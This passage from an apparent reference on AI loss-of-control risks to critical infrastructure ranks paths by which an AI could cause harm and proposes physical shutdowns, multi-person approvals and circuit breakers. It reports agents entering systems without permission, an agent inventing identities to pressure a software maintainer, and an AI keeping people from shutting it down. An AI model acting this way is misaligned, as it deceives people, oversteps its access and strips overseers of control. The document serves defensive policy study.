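| 4. Power and cooling for AI itself | To a few data centres | This path could make switching off harder | Usually, if staff are on site | Yes |
| 5. Advice that people follow | To everyone who uses the same tool | Yes, except for decisions already carried out | They see the advice, but may miss the error | Yes |
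| 6. Bounded controllers | To one process, or several with shared software | Yes, if ordinary control can take over | Usually | Yes |

Unauthorised entry matters most because the owner's limits on approved AI may not apply and nobody is supervising the connection. It can also lead to the other paths. For example, an AI that broke into a platform for home batteries would gain control of every battery on it.

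Code-writing tools rank second because their changes can remain after the tools are switched off. Engineers would then have to find every program a tool had changed and restore older versions they trusted. If the tool had been in use for years, they might have few such versions. However, an engineer can normally test a program before loading it, a check that an intruder could bypass.

Device platforms can do harm much faster. Each battery or charger protects itself, but it can't detect that 100,000 others have received the same command. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, automatic protection on the grid disconnects some customers to prevent a wider collapse. Recovery should be easier than after control logic has been altered, because most devices can return to their own settings once the platform stops sending commands.

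An AI that managed its own data centre's power and cooling could do little direct harm to the public. This class of access still ranks above advice, because cutting the power to a data centre is one of the least harmful ways to stop an AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to operate at global scale, roughly in order of how much damage shutting each one down would do to other people. Data centres are first, with the least damage, and the power grid is last. If an AI could keep people from shutting down its data centre, they would have to consider a much more harmful shutdown.

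Bad advice from an AI can affect a whole region if a control room follows it. People can stop following the advice, but they may be slow to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Bounded controllers rank last because they can produce only a few outputs, provided that the limits are set outside the AI's own software. This is the most certain position in the table. The order of the first three is much less certain, and a network with good monitoring or a platform with unusually broad reach could change it.

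The order also depends on the type of failure. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI tries to undermine people, from accidental loss of control, in which systems interact too fast or people become too dependent on them. In an accident, device platforms would probably move to the top, because a bad command can reach every device before anyone reacts, whereas ordinary testing catches many unintentional mistakes in code. Unauthorised entry would move down, but not to the bottom, because the agents in the summer's incidents got into systems they had no permission to use even though, the Institute for Security and Technology concluded, they were focused on completing their tasks and had no broader goal.

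### Does a capable AI need permission?

One objection to restricting the access that owners grant is that an AI could still break in, or talk people into letting it in. Events in 2026 strengthened this objection. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems couldn't yet operate on their own for long enough to cause loss of control. In July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the intrusion at Hugging Face involved about 17,600 autonomous actions over four and a half days. The February conclusion is therefore no longer very reassuring, although operating inside one company for four and a half days is still far from escaping everyone's control.

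An AI has now also tried to work through people in practice. During tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who noticed and refused.

RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that an AI can never be sure of persuading someone and risks exposure each time it tries. They recommend that owners make persuasion unreliable by requiring several people to authorise sensitive actions.

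Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one employee, and that a dangerous change needs approval from three people who decide independently. The chance of persuading all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the AI tried this at 500 waterworks, it would succeed at about four on average, compared with 100 if one approval were enough. But it would still have about a 98% chance of succeeding at one or more of them. The protection is also much weaker if two of the approvers usually trust the first instead of deciding independently.

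Even an AI that could break in would benefit from having permission. Breaking in takes time and may set off an alarm, while an approved account gives immediate access and makes the AI's commands look normal. Permission to read data helps too, since agents in the *PLCBench* test did lasting harm more often when they had a fuller view of the process. Granted access also matters more in accidents, where the AI may never try to get past a restriction. But because an AI might also break in, an inventory of approved AI systems doesn't cover everything an uncontrolled AI could reach.

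### How far physical limits go

The main counterargument is that physical protection, manual operation and the differences between sites would limit the harm however capable the AI was. Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would face the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They think layers of protection could delay such a system and make it easier to detect, though they don't expect perfect security.

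*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people have already defeated many of the safeguards RAND mentions. Stuxnet, for instance, reached a plant with no internet connection. That attack took a state's resources, so it doesn't show that disconnecting a plant is useless. The reply's objection about time is harder to answer. Protecting the world's infrastructure could take years, and few decision-makers are convinced that they need to start. Its author still hopes that the approach can work, because it would also protect against people who misuse AI.

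Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that owners can't rely on always out-defending attackers who use AI. Steffenson proposes avoiding some of these problems by identifying the functions that must not fail and redesigning the plant to put its most catastrophic failures "out of digital reach". The float switch that cuts the pump's power does this for overflow, and a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chemical does it for overdosing. Both work regardless of who sent a command or how intelligent the sender was.

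This is the most convincing version of the bounded-harm argument, but safety equipment is better at preventing destruction than at maintaining service. A water utility with 40 sites may have enough trained staff to run only ten by hand. If all 40 shut down together, the region would run short of water even if the safety equipment worked perfectly at every site.

Local variety reduces the chance that all 40 shut down together, since a harmful change designed for one plant may do nothing at the next. It has slowed human attackers because learning about each plant takes time. It will probably slow AI less, because many agents can study different plants at once, and the Booz Allen tests suggest that agents can already navigate unfamiliar systems. Shared suppliers also make plants more alike. Variety therefore seems the least dependable of the three limits over the next few years, and physical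 protection the most dependable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls for stronger critical infrastructure, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. This is one of the few measures that appeal to both sides of the argument, because it helps against storms, ordinary faults and human attackers even if no AI ever escapes control.

### When switching off is expensive

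An AI can be hard to shut down even if it doesn't resist. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture", in which people become more dependent on AI over several years and lose their skills and their means of oversight.

Most of the evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI comes from outside infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began using it. A plant operator might go much longer without practising. Turning off most of today's learned controllers would mainly waste energy, but the valves at Yokkaichi are more worrying because experienced people were the fallback.

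Dependence can also make an ordinary outage or an attack on an AI supplier more damaging. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) warns that attackers could shut down AI systems that already support many US services, and it wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy as companies build AI into complex systems.

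A simple rule shows how dependence could delay a decision to shut an AI down. Let *p* be the probability that people have really lost control, *H* the harm if the AI keeps running, and *C* the cost of turning it off. Shutting it down is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

If an AI could cause $50 billion in harm and shutting it down would cost $2 billion, shutdown is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 4%. If dependence on the AI has raised the cost of shutdown to $20 billion, the probability has to exceed 40%, so officials would wait for much stronger evidence while the AI kept running. This calculation omits the chance that the shutdown fails, which would make them hesitate even more.

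Getting that evidence may be difficult. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, describes four exercises in which participants played senior US security officials during a huge cyberattack. They learned only about a week into the scenario that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had also taken over systems such as water and power controls. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a detailed plan before any such crisis. Because participants were discussing an invented scenario, the exercises show what officials might need, not how a real AI would behave.

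The most drastic options are also the least attractive. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary RAND study, considers three responses to an AI that has spread around the world:

| Option | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Shut down the global internet | Too many cables and alternative routes to do it completely, and enormous economic damage |
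| Disable electronics with a nuclear explosion at high altitude | Severe harm to the systems people depend on, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Send specialised AI tools after the rogue AI | Uncertain to work, and the tools might need considerable freedom themselves |

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that the study concluded none of the three is a reliable solution. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article about the study, notes that the internet's many spare routes protect it well in a war between people but are a disadvantage if people need to shut it down.

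Gruetzemacher reserves an emergency shutdown of the power supply for the most extreme cases, since it could affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Turning off a single data centre belongs in the mildest class of response. A widely used model runs in several data centres, so turning off one wouldn't be enough, but even turning off all of them would do far less harm than a blackout. This difference in harm is a strong reason to keep AI from controlling its own power supply, even when that control could save some electricity.

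### Protection for each class

Researchers have proposed a measure that fits each class of path, though some proposals are quite general. None of the sources here recommends anything specifically for tools that write control logic or for fleets of devices, so how the measure applies in those two rows is this reference's own interpretation.

| Class of path | Protective measure | Who recommends it |
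|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised entry | Redesign plants so that no digital command can cause the worst failures | Steffenson |
| Tools that write control logic | Grant only the permissions the task needs, such as drafting a program but not loading it | Stix and colleagues |
| Platforms that command many devices | Study how failures could spread, and add automatic circuit breakers that stop unusual commands | Stix and colleagues; Gruetzemacher |
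| Power and cooling for AI itself | Keep a physical shutdown that people control and software can't override | Gruetzemacher |
| Advice that people follow | Have staff think a problem through slowly, and require several people to approve dangerous actions | *International AI Safety Report 2026*; Vermeer and Heitzenrater |
| Bounded controllers | Keep ordinary automation or manual operation ready to take over | The nine security agencies |

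Gruetzemacher proposes physical shutdown for large energy systems, with two people present to authorise a restart. Extending this to data centres is a small step and should be among the cheapest measures in the table, because data centres already have circuit breakers that a person can open. The owner mainly has to ensure that software cannot close them again.

Circuit breakers for device platforms need more careful design. Gruetzemacher wants the AI to be disconnected if its breaker fails, which is sensible for a system that trades shares or answers emails. But if 100,000 batteries are supplying the grid and all stop at once, the disconnection could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. A safer design would have each device return to its own settings after a different delay, like the random delay in British electric car chargers.
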